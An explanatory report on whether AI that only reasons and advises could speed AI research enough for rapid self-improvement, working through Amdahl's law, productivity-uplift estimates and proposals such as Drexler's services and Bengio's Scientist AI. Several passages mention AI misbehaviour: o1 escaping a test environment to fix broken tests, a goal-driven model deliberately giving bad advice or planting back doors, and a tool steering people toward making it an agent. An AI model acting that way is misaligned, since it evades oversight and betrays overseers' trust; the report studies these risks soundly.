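# Whether AI that only reasons and advises could still speed up AI research enough for rapid self-improvement

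## Reasoning without autonomy, and how AI models get better

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Many of the strongest current AI systems also act autonomously, carrying out the steps they decide on without a person approving each one. Some proposals for safer AI would develop the reasoning without the autonomy. Models would keep getting better at mathematics, programming and scientific argument, but people would decide what to run and what to do with the answers.

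Such models could help with AI research by suggesting ideas, writing code, interpreting experiments and answering researchers' questions. If that help were good enough, the next models might arrive much sooner, and they would help more. People have long worried that machines might speed up their own improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio, 2026).

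### One problem, three ways of using a model

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, trying approaches and checking them. Developers train this skill largely on problems whose answers a computer can verify. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, models attempt mathematics and coding problems and learn from whether they succeed.

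An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a long series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A non-autonomous model only answers requests, while people or fixed programs decide what to run and what happens next. The same model can be used either way, depending on what its developer connects it to.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its own use of AI in *When AI builds itself*. One incident in the paper illustrates the difference. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and someone had to find the cause.

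Suppose the engineer on duty has only a model that answers questions. The engineer copies the error messages and a list of recent changes into a chat window. The model replies with the most likely causes and a way to check each. The engineer picks one, runs the check, waits to see whether the job crashes, and reports back. The model may be doing most of the thinking, but every round has to wait for a person to read, choose and type, and the work stops when the engineer goes home.

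In a propose-and-test loop, a fixed program takes the engineer's place. It prompts the model for a combination of settings, launches a small job with them, records whether the job crashed, and adds the result to the next prompt. The program can repeat this all night, but the model only chooses what to propose. It cannot stop varying the settings and check the data or a different machine instead, unless somebody has written that option into the program. The loop also needs an outcome that a computer can score, which is easy for a crash but much harder for a training run that finishes but produces a weaker model than it should.

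Anthropic actually used an agent. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally have expected. Some of the time was saved by good guesses about the cause, which Claude could also have made in a chat window, and some by not having to wait for a person between guesses. Anthropic doesn't say how much time each saved. Most recent evidence about AI and research speed has the same problem because it comes from agents.

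The line between a loop and an agent is not always sharp. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu et al., 2026) describes a system in which a manager component moves the work through four set stages, from a feasibility check to studies of what each component contributes. Each experiment can run for at most an hour. But the model writes the plan and code for every experiment, and no person approves them one by one, so the system counts as an agent.

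### How a frontier model improves

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, improve mainly through more training compute and software progress. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, which companies increase by buying more chips and running them for longer. Software progress is the gain in capability from better algorithms, data and training methods, with computing power held fixed. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact split between the two. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research guesses that about two thirds of progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs.

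Research help from AI affects software first. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model for further research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Software progress comes from a repeated cycle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A slightly finer split into idea, code, experiment, analysis and decision is useful here. For example, a researcher suspects that showing a model its training data in a different order would help. The researcher changes the training program, trains several small models with and without the change, compares them, and decides whether to drop the idea, try it on a larger model or build it into the next big run. The computing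 power used for the small models is called experiment compute, and it takes up chips that could otherwise be used for the final training run.

| Step | What a non-autonomous model can supply | What stays with people or fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Candidate ideas, objections, predictions of what will work | Choosing which ideas to pursue |
| Code | Training code, tests, datasets and bug fixes on request | Accepting the code and running it |
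| Experiment | Advice on design and size; diagnosis when a run fails | Launching, watching and stopping runs; waiting for the chips |
| Analysis | Statistics, charts, rival explanations of a result | Supplying the data; judging which results to trust |
| Decision | A recommendation with reasons | The choice itself |

So a non-autonomous model can help at every step, but it helps least with the experiment. Its answers can't make a training job finish sooner, although a good one may show that the job isn't worth starting. Large runs also need monitoring, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that the researchers who do it rely on rules of thumb and intervene on the fly, which is hard to do through questions and answers.

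The decision step depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic has tested this in a way that closely fits non-autonomous use. Its researchers collected 129 moments from real working sessions when a colleague had taken a detour, on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. They showed various Claude models the record up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answer with what the colleague had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

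Those were moments where the human had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A researcher mid-project does not know which kind of moment it is, so the result supports using a model for a second opinion much more than it supports following its advice by default.

### What withholding autonomy is supposed to achieve

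Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out a detailed case for AI without agency, by which they mean the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain data. The other answers questions, giving a probability for each answer. More generally, the case for withholding autonomy can rest on any of these claims:

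- The system itself cannot pursue goals of its own.
- People see each step between a model's suggestion and its effect on the world.
- Progress stays slow enough for safeguards to keep up.

They are easy to run together, and each can hold while another fails.

Whether a system has goals depends heavily on its training. Bengio and colleagues would train the Scientist AI only to estimate probabilities. Its training objective would have a single best solution, so that more computing power brings it closer to the right answer and gives it no reason to act. An ordinary reasoning model is not trained this way. Denying it tools limits how it could pursue a goal, but doesn't guarantee that it has no goals.

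Human oversight depends more on the arrangement around the model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues count someone as overseeing research only if that person understands the process and exercises informed control over it. The engineer with the chat window has a fair chance of meeting that standard. Someone who arrives after a loop has tested ten thousand proposals overnight has a list of scores and may understand very little about how the top-scoring one works. Volume is a problem even where the rules require human review. At Anthropic, agents write most of the code, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

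The claim about pace concerns whether the rest of society can keep up. In a 2023 safety framework quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Chan, Winter and colleagues give a reason why some defences would lag. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and inject them one patient at a time. Laws and institutions also take years to adjust, and AI may do little to speed that up.

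The main uses that Bengio and colleagues foresee for a Scientist AI include helping scientists to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress" and helping to build still smarter AI more safely than agents could. Their system could therefore work as intended and still leave society less time to prepare for what comes next. The pace of AI progress could double even if the model had no goals and a person read its every answer, so whether AI that only reasons and advises can greatly speed up AI research bears mainly on the third claim. It also bears on oversight, because people in a hurry check less carefully.

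### Faster researchers and faster progress

The large productivity gains reported at AI companies do not translate directly into faster AI progress. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve with AI help than without it.

By Redwood Research's definition, a labour uplift of 4 means that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI help and having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, with no AI. Finishing one task in a quarter of the time does not meet this standard, nor does producing four times as much of something hardly worth producing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separates "speed" from "value" in its survey of AI users because people take on extra jobs when AI can do them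 quickly, and the time saved on those jobs overstates the benefit.

Even a true fourfold uplift shrinks on its way to the progress multiplier. Redwood Research's rough formula for the pace of software progress is

software pace = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

With four times the labour and no extra compute, the pace of research rises by a factor of only 4^0.55, or about 2.15, because the faster researchers still wait for the same chips. Redwood Research credits a third of AI progress to bigger training runs, which faster researchers do not change. Two thirds of 2.15 plus one third of 1 gives a progress multiplier of roughly 1.75. Doubling the pace of progress this way would require a labour uplift of about 5.3.

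The exponents are guesses, and the multiplier depends heavily on them. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible". The same fourfold uplift gives a multiplier of about 2.1 with an exponent of 0.7 and about 1.3 with 0.3.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, standard economic assumptions give a labour uplift of about 2.8, the square root of 8. Under Redwood Research's formula, that uplift makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. Overall AI progress, which also depends on training compute, would be about 1.5 times as fast on the same two-to-one split between software and compute. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions,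 and the true figure is lower if AI code is wordier than human code. The same calculation works for non-autonomous models, but it needs a different starting figure, because Anthropic's staff were working with agents.

Part of this shrinkage follows from Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps that stay slow limit how much a whole job can speed up.

### What counts as rapid

A doubling of the pace means ten years of progress in five. Anthropic has used this as a threshold, and in April 2026 it judged its AI-driven speedup to be well short of a sustained doubling. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that by November METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

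Making several years of progress in one year would be a larger change. A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would progress as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024, which would be three times as fast. The research group Forethought interviewed AI researchers about a future with abundant AI labour for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* and arrived at a speedup of 2 to 20 times. Chan, Winter and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for years of advances compressed into months or less.

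A pace of progress that keeps accelerating is different in kind from one that is faster but steady. In a software intelligence explosion, each better AI speeds up the making of the next, without more chips, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. If the speedup is too small to do that, the initial burst fades. A software intelligence explosion need not look dramatic at the start. A constant pace of twice normal yields six years of progress in three calendar years. A pace that is 1.5 times normal in the first year and doubles every year yields ten and a half years of progress in the same period, and twelve more in the fourth year alone.

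People building safeguards can plan much more easily if the faster pace is steady. A regulator who expected to have four years before some capability arrived would have two, and could know that from the start. If the pace keeps accelerating, a regulator who correctly measures this year's speed and projects from it will still expect the capability later than it arrives.

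## Arguments that AI can improve AI without being an agent

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion stayed theoretical for more than half a century, but frontier AI companies now take it seriously, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Good's argument doesn't depend on a single machine that pursues some goal and keeps rewriting itself to get better at it, though people often picture one. If only such a machine could set off an explosion, withholding autonomy would prevent it. Several later writers have described how AI could improve AI without a machine of this kind.

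### Good's argument, step by step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

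The argument does not require the machine to have goals. The definition also requires more abilities than the conclusion needs, because a machine that was brilliant at designing AI but hopeless at diplomacy would do just as well. The machine would not have to start anything itself, either. People could ask it for a design, build what it described and put the next request to the new machine.

The argument is weaker on speed because it doesn't establish how long people would take to build and test the better machine that an AI "could design". Suppose a new model needs six months of design work and three months of training and testing. An AI adviser that does all the design in an afternoon cuts the cycle from nine months to about three. A better adviser could shorten it further only by finding designs that train faster or need less testing, although each new model might be a bigger improvement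 on the last. Good also assumed that further improvements would not become too hard to find, and mathematical models of accelerating progress depend largely on that assumption.

### Drexler's research services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of how AI could improve without any agent improving itself. Drexler found it quite plausible that AI could speed up its own development, but thought other writers had tied the idea to a particularly risky form, in which all the research ability sits inside a single agent that acts in the world and rewrites itself. Such a machine might not be, in I. J. Good's words, "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

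Drexler starts instead from the work that AI researchers do, and argues roughly as follows:

- Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
- The AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
- So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all AI research tasks, a little at a time.

The conclusion follows, but the first line assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute, and Drexler labels it a hypothesis. It also covers only tasks that people perform, so the argument gives no reason to expect shorter waits for training runs to finish. The argument includes no dates either. Drexler calls the automation "asymptotically" complete, meaning that the part left to people shrinks towards zero, but it could stay large for a long time.

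In this account, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Separate services might develop training algorithms, build tests of ability, search for better network designs or lay out chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them needs an AI that is good at everything. Other services would interpret a client's request, ask for clarification, suggest ways to meet the request and collect feedback afterwards.

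Translation, one of Drexler's examples, shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a company wants a better translation system. A development service trains one, a testing service compares it with the old version, and the company releases a fixed product that only translates text. While training the system, the development service finds a method that needs less data. Engineers use that method to build the next development service, which then produces the next translator sooner. This is what Drexler means by "stable systems build stable systems". The technology has, in a sense, improved itself, but no system in the chain has modified itself.

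Putting everything inside one agent would not make improving AI easier, because the agent would need the same research skills and its builders would also have to make it tightly integrated and able to run itself. Drexler concludes that AI development could produce such agents but does not need them.

### What Drexler leaves to people

By 2017 researchers had programs that tuned training settings, discovered better learning rules and found better network designs. In each case a person had first defined the space of options to search. Drexler expected human insight to remain necessary "for some time to come" to define new search spaces, invent fundamentally new architectures and training methods, and choose tasks. In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good had similarly credited machines with greater speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people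 with greater imagination.

Drexler thought that automating even narrow kinds of search could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas. He also expected people to guide product development, since a product has to do what somebody wants. He saw little pressure to hand strategic decisions over to AI, because the stakes are high, speed matters less, and people have time to weigh advice.

Basic research is the exception, because Drexler thought it could be safe and effective with relatively little human guidance, and that people could monitor it from outside the main loop. This limits how much of his case applies to non-autonomous models. A model that answers requests, or a propose-and-test loop, can do AI's share of the work when people supply the ideas and define the search, and AI writes and tests the code. But Drexler also describes development at a pace that "has no obvious limits", in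 which people mostly play little part. A service that develops and tests new AI systems for weeks without anyone approving its steps is an autonomous agent by this report's definition, even if its task is bounded and it never changes its own code.

Drexler gives good reasons to think that rapid improvement doesn't require a self-rewriting agent with open-ended goals, but he doesn't show that research would go as fast if a person or a fixed program decided each next step.

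Drexler's (2019) workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, call the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The model is about half right as a description of today's AI companies. When Claude spent two hours tracking down the fault that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it was doing a bounded task for a client, much as Drexler would have expected, but it was also choosing its own next steps.

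### Scientist AI and how fast it might go

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose is much further from an agent than many of Drexler's services. It would explain data and answer questions, and people would do the rest. In each research cycle, the system would use the existing data to give a probability to each of several competing theories, then suggest experiments that would help tell the theories apart. Humans would carry out or simulate these experiments and add the results to the data for the next cycle.

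The system would favour experiments with a high expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result reduces uncertainty about the theories. Suppose a new training recipe produced a better model, but the model also trained for longer than usual. The two changes look equally likely to explain the improvement. Repeating the same run would give the same result under both explanations, so its expected gain is zero. Running the old recipe for the longer time would help distinguish them. If the extra time was responsible, that run might have a 90% chance of matching the improvement, compared with 10% if the recipe was responsible. Either outcome would then move the odds from 50–50 to 90–10 in favour of one explanation, removing about 0.53 of the original one bit of uncertainty.

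A model that reliably picked experiments like the second would speed up research without running any itself, because researchers would need fewer experiments for each finding. This is probably the most direct reason to think a purely advisory AI could matter for AI research, where experiments are expensive.

Bengio and colleagues expect a non-agentic AI system to accelerate science dramatically, but they don't estimate by how much. They discuss the speed of AI research mainly as a danger of the path companies are already on. They argue that once an AI matches the best researchers in a laboratory, the chips that trained it can run many copies in parallel, and those copies speed up work on the next generation. There might be only a short time between AI that poses moderate risks and far more powerful AI that poses severe ones.

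That worry applies in part to Bengio and colleagues' own proposal, the Scientist AI, because many copies of a question-answering system can run in parallel as easily as many copies of an agent. Humans would still have to carry out the experiments, which would hold a Scientist AI back. Bengio and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI innovation no longer requires humans, so a laboratory that used a Scientist AI would not meet that definition, however much faster it became.

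The proposal to use the system to build smarter AI is also narrow. Bengio and colleagues want human scientists to use it to find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so how. They would rather not use an agent for that research, because an agent with its own aims might insert a back door into the code it wrote. LawZero, the nonprofit that now develops these ideas under Bengio's scientific direction, has stated more cautious aims: speeding up scientific discovery, overseeing agents and understanding AI risks. However, an explanation of how to build a safe superintelligence would also partly explain how to build superintelligence in general, so the knowledge is hard to separate.

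Bengio and colleagues treat feedback more strictly than the usual distinction between agents and non-agents does. They explain that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent just by repeatedly feeding its own outputs and new observations into the next query. A propose-and-test loop does something very similar when it adds a score to the next prompt. The model inside the loop is still non-autonomous, but a developer who followed Bengio and colleagues closely might rule out the loop. That would remove much of the possible speed, since every test would again have to wait for a person.

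More recent work on Scientist AI focuses on whether the system would have goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical safety case for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. If the safety case holds, people could trust the system's advice more than an ordinary model's, and would probably check it less and act on it sooner.

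### People and AI improving AI together

The proposals so far treat the human role mainly as a safeguard. Weston and Foerster, researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that human involvement also makes research faster. They want companies to build AI specifically to do research with people instead of trying to remove people as quickly as possible.

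Weston and Foerster argue partly from the history of AI, in which big advances have often combined new data with a new method. Researchers assembled ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and then AlexNet, a neural network, made striking progress on it. More recently, collections of problems with checkable answers and a new training method led to reasoning models. Each advance took people much effort and many dead ends, so an AI that helped them search for new data and methods should bring the next one sooner. Weston and Foerster add that models became good at coding because developers worked hard on coding. They expect the same to happen with research collaboration if developers build tests and training data for it.

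They list joint tasks ranging from choosing problems and brainstorming methods to designing experiments and analysing errors. A non-autonomous model could contribute to all of these by answering questions. But they also want people and AI to run experiments together in multi-step workflows, and they call their systems "collaborative AI agents". Their proposal keeps people involved but doesn't necessarily require them to approve each action.

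The history makes it plausible that AI help speeds up research, but it does not show that people and AI together are faster than AI alone. Weston and Foerster base that claim on AI being too immature to improve itself fully, as of December 2025, and on people and AI having different strengths. They also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, which implies that the speed advantage of working together should shrink. They still expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, though people would have more chances to steer along the way.

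### Whether AI that doesn't act can be good enough

Critics of these ideas usually contrast agents with "tools". A tool works out an answer and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries the answer out. Some critics argue that a tool would never be good enough to matter much, and others that it would be useful but people would soon replace it with an agent. Only the first argument is a reason to expect slow progress from non-autonomous models.

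In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that choosing actions makes an AI better at learning and inference as well as at acting. One example is choosing what data to learn from. A setting might work up to some value between 0 and 1 and fail above it. A learner that tests random values needs roughly a thousand tests to locate the limit to within a thousandth. A learner that chooses each test based on the previous result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about ten.

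The saving comes from feedback, which doesn't require autonomy. A researcher could ask a model for each of the ten tests, run it, and report the result back to the model. Being interrupted ten times is a nuisance, but far better than running a thousand experiments.

Many of Gwern's other "actions" happen inside the machine. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute before answering, or which examples to train on next. These choices can make a model much more capable without giving it any power over the outside world. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. But all that play took place in training. The finished program would be no worse at Go if it were used purely as an adviser, with a person asking it for a move and then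 deciding whether to make it.

The same is true of current reasoning models, which also learn by trial and error only in training. Gwern's point is therefore a stronger objection to AI that never learns by acting, such as the Scientist AI, than to a model that acts in training and only answers questions afterwards. It would also be an objection to a rule against training models on long research projects, if those projects turn out to be where models learn good research judgement.

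Gwern also argues more generally that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true, but it does not show how large the gap is. A tool could fall well short of the best agent and still double the pace of research. *Tools versus agents*, an earlier post, makes a similar comparison when it calls agents "much more useful" for plans that involve research and experiments.

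A more basic doubt in the same post is whether developers can produce a superintelligent AI without giving it goals at some stage. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped a test environment to fix some broken tests. If this is right, reasoning and agency are hard to separate. A model with goals can still give good research advice, but it might sometimes give bad advice on purpose, and researchers who suspected this would have to spend time checking.

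### Whether people would go on using it

Gwern accepts that tools are useful but predicts, on economic grounds, that agents will replace them. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. A competitor that removes the person has no such limit. Gwern also describes chess played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human partner mainly chose between the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, sometimes just a misclick.

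AI research is slower than share trading, so the pressure to use agents varies more. If an experiment takes a day and the researcher needs an hour to read the result and approve the next experiment, removing the researcher saves only 4% of the time. If the experiment takes ten minutes and the researcher still needs an hour, removing the researcher makes the cycle seven times as fast. Companies would be most tempted to use agents where experiments are short and cheap, which is also where a fixed program can most easily replace the researcher.

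Stuart Armstrong gives a different reason in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. The tool is itself one of those resources, and if it is very capable, it may be the most valuable one. For almost any goal, the best plan might then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan could do this without stating it openly, by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

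This doesn't require the tool to want anything, despite the title. A laboratory might ask a non-autonomous model how to get through experiments faster, and the model might honestly answer that it should be given access to the computing cluster. Replying to comments on the post, Armstrong accepts that he has described a toy case and that the real question is how far it generalises. A tool that may propose only certain kinds of plan, or that answers only narrow questions about a piece of code, would have fewer chances to suggest this. One commenter raised a more ordinary route to the same result, asking how anyone would stop people from making a tool slightly more of an agent each time it seemed like a good idea.

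Neither Armstrong's argument nor Gwern's economic one gives any reason to think that non-autonomous models would be slow. Armstrong's even depends on the tool being very good at planning. If they are right, companies may use such models only for a while, which some people would accept. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* considers the suggestion that question-answering AI has to last only until it has made all current thinking about AI obsolete. It calls this an excuse for going ahead without a plan, but admits it has some truth. On that view, fast progress is the reason to build such systems, because they have to find something better before people give in and use agents.

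## How the human share of the work limits the speedup

In Gwern's trading firm, a person caused half the delay, so even infinitely fast software could at most double the firm's speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for computers with many processors.

### Amdahl's law

Count the time that a piece of research took before AI as 1. AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, so that part now takes p/s. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

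speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, if a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI makes 28 hours of that work ten times as fast (p = 0.7, s = 10), those 28 hours shrink to 2.8 and the other 12 stay the same. The week's work then takes 14.8 hours, a speedup of 2.7. Even if AI did its part instantly, 12 hours would remain, so the speedup can never exceed about 3.3. If AI speeds up 38 of the 40 hours (p = 0.95), the speedup is 6.9 and can never exceed 20. These numbers are hypothetical.

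The human share is the fraction of the original research time taken by steps that still need a person, here 1 − p. Once AI is fairly fast, reducing the human share helps more than making the AI faster. In the first example, increasing the AI's speed from ten times to a hundred times raises the speedup only from 2.7 to 3.3. Halving the human share with the tenfold AI raises it from 2.7 to 4.3.

Research can go much faster even if people keep a large role. A doubling is possible as long as the human share of the work is below one half, and a tenfold speedup as long as it is below one tenth. The calculation covers only researchers' working time, so it gives a labour uplift, not a progress multiplier.

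### The cost of using a model that cannot act

Agents need instructions and checking too, but a non-autonomous model takes up more of people's time, because someone has to carry every request, answer and error message back and forth. Anthropic's staff worked this way with early chatbots, copying short pieces of code into their text editors. If this extra work takes a fraction h of the original research time, the formula becomes

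speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + h)

An overhead of h = 0.1 means four hours in the original 40-hour week.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Tenfold faster AI, no overhead | Tenfold faster AI, h = 0.1 | Instant AI, no overhead | Instant AI, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 4.1 | 20 | 6.7 |

The same four hours of overhead reduce the speedup by about a fifth in the first row and two fifths in the second. Overhead matters most when the model can do nearly everything else, because it then makes up a larger share of the remaining human work.

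In practice, h would depend on how people use the model. A person spends little time per hour of work saved when one request returns a complete training program, but much more when finding a bug takes twenty exchanges. In a propose-and-test loop, a person writes the program and the scoring rule, and each proposal after that takes almost no human time. The overhead is therefore much smaller for work that a computer can score.

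Withholding autonomy can also increase the human share, because people take back steps such as launching runs and reading logs. In an invented example, an agent that covered 80% of the work with an overhead of 0.03 would give a speedup of 3.2, while a non-autonomous model that covered 70% with an overhead of 0.1 would give 2.1. Withholding autonomy would then reduce the speedup by about a third, but research would still go about twice as fast as without AI.

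### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a more detailed model of where the human time goes. A task consists of E small decisions. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, verify the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces that the AI can handle. Liang assumes that each of these four costs grows in proportion to the task, so

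human effort = (ν + c_verify + c_correct + c_decompose) × E

A better AI reduces the terms in the bracket, but as long as any of them is above zero, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Liang admits that this essentially restates the assumptions. Less obviously, there is no intermediate stage in which human effort grows more slowly than the task. It stays proportional to the task's size unless the AI handles the whole task.

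Liang's simulations give values for the bracket, counting the work of specifying one novel decision as 1. With 30% of decisions novel and a fairly weak AI, human work averaged 0.84 per decision. It fell to 0.36 with a stronger AI that made fewer errors, caught 80% of the errors it made, and needed less checking. Specifying the novel decisions accounted for 0.30 of that, which no improvement in the AI's accuracy could remove.

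A model that cannot run anything has a harder time catching its own errors. If the stronger AI caught none of them, Liang's formula would put human effort at about 0.51 instead of 0.36, an increase of roughly 40%. The actual increase should be smaller, because a reasoning model finds some errors by thinking, and a fixed program can run tests and send back the failures.

Reliability over many steps also matters. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds only 0.6% of the time, and a person who wants each stretch between checks to be at least 80% reliable has to check every four steps. At 99% per step, they can check every 22 steps. Higher reliability thus lets an agent's user check less often. Someone who asks a non-autonomous model for one step at a time sees every step anyway, and benefits only by asking for larger pieces of work.

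Liang's result rests on five assumptions, and each can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One high-level instruction settles many decisions | Falls, perhaps by a large factor |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The AI guesses some novel decisions correctly | Falls, but stays proportional to the task |
| People must inspect the output | Tests or proofs check it automatically | Checking no longer grows with the task |
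| People know what they want beforehand | They find out only when they see results | Rises, because they must keep reacting |
| The AI doesn't learn during the task | It learns the person's wishes as it goes | Specifying grows much more slowly than the task |

Liang thinks the last of these is the most likely way for the model to be proved wrong. The third is already false for much of AI research, where a program can measure whether new training code runs faster or a small model scores higher.

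Liang uses this model to argue that AI will speed up routine engineering but not the discovery of new architectures and training methods, where insights have to come one after another and extra copies of an AI don't help. But a task is novel in the model when the AI doesn't know what the person wants, which is different from not knowing how to achieve it. "Find a training method that reaches this score with half the computing power" takes one sentence to specify but may take years to solve. Liang accepts that tasks with a complete, checkable goal need only a fixed amount of human effort, and gives chip design optimisation as an example. The model is therefore little help in predicting how fast AI could solve the hard problems that researchers can state clearly.

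The speedup can also be very large when human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Cutting the human work per decision to a tenth makes people ten times as productive, however large the task is. In Liang's model of teams, a single project gains much less than this. When AI makes each person ten times as productive, the best team size for one large task drops from 100 people to 18, because each person produces more for the others to integrate, and the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. But the original 100 people could now run more than five such projects at once, with ten times the total output. How much AI progress gains from this depends on how many projects can proceed without waiting for one another's results.

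### The dispute over AI 2027

Amdahl's law is also central to a dispute over AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that AI would speed up software progress 5 times once it could do all the coding, 25 times once it could do the whole job of the best researchers, and then 250 and 2,000 times at later stages of the scenario, when it was far beyond that.

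Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, objected that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the work. Besides experiments, AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else. Newman imagined 200 such activities, each taking at least 0.1% of the effort. If AI were superb at 190 of them but little better than people at the other ten, those ten would still take at least 1% of the original effort, limiting the speedup to a factor of 100.

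Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Newman that the scenario's definitions rule this out. An AI that can do the whole job of the best researchers doesn't need people for any activity. It works 30 times as fast as they do, so it would be 30 times faster even on the ten hardest activities, without being any more skilled. That raises the limit on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought that a serious objection would have to rest on computing power. Newman agreed that the argument from Amdahl's law had mainly depended on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but still doubted that AI with such broad abilities would arrive as soon as the forecast assumed.

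Greenblatt's defence doesn't work for non-autonomous models, because when people decide what to run and what happens next, some steps stay at human speed however capable the model is. Newman's limit then applies. It is a strong argument against 250-fold or 2,000-fold speedups but a weak one against a doubling, which would still be possible if people kept forty times as much of the work as in Newman's example.

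### When people change what they work on

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. METR (2026) gives an example where they don't. An engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. AI then halves the time per piece of code. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, which is the speedup of 1.33 that Amdahl's law gives. But the engineer still works eight hours and now writes four documents and eight pieces of code. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speedup measured on the new tasks is 1.5.

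The gain in value lies between these two limits. The engineer could have kept the old mix of work and produced 33% more of everything, so a different choice should be at least as good. But the extra code is probably worth less than the first four pieces, or the engineer would have written more of it before. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves both limits for people who divide their time well and whose output doubles in value when they double every kind of work. Under those conditions, Amdahl's law gives a minimum gain in labour productivity, not a maximum.

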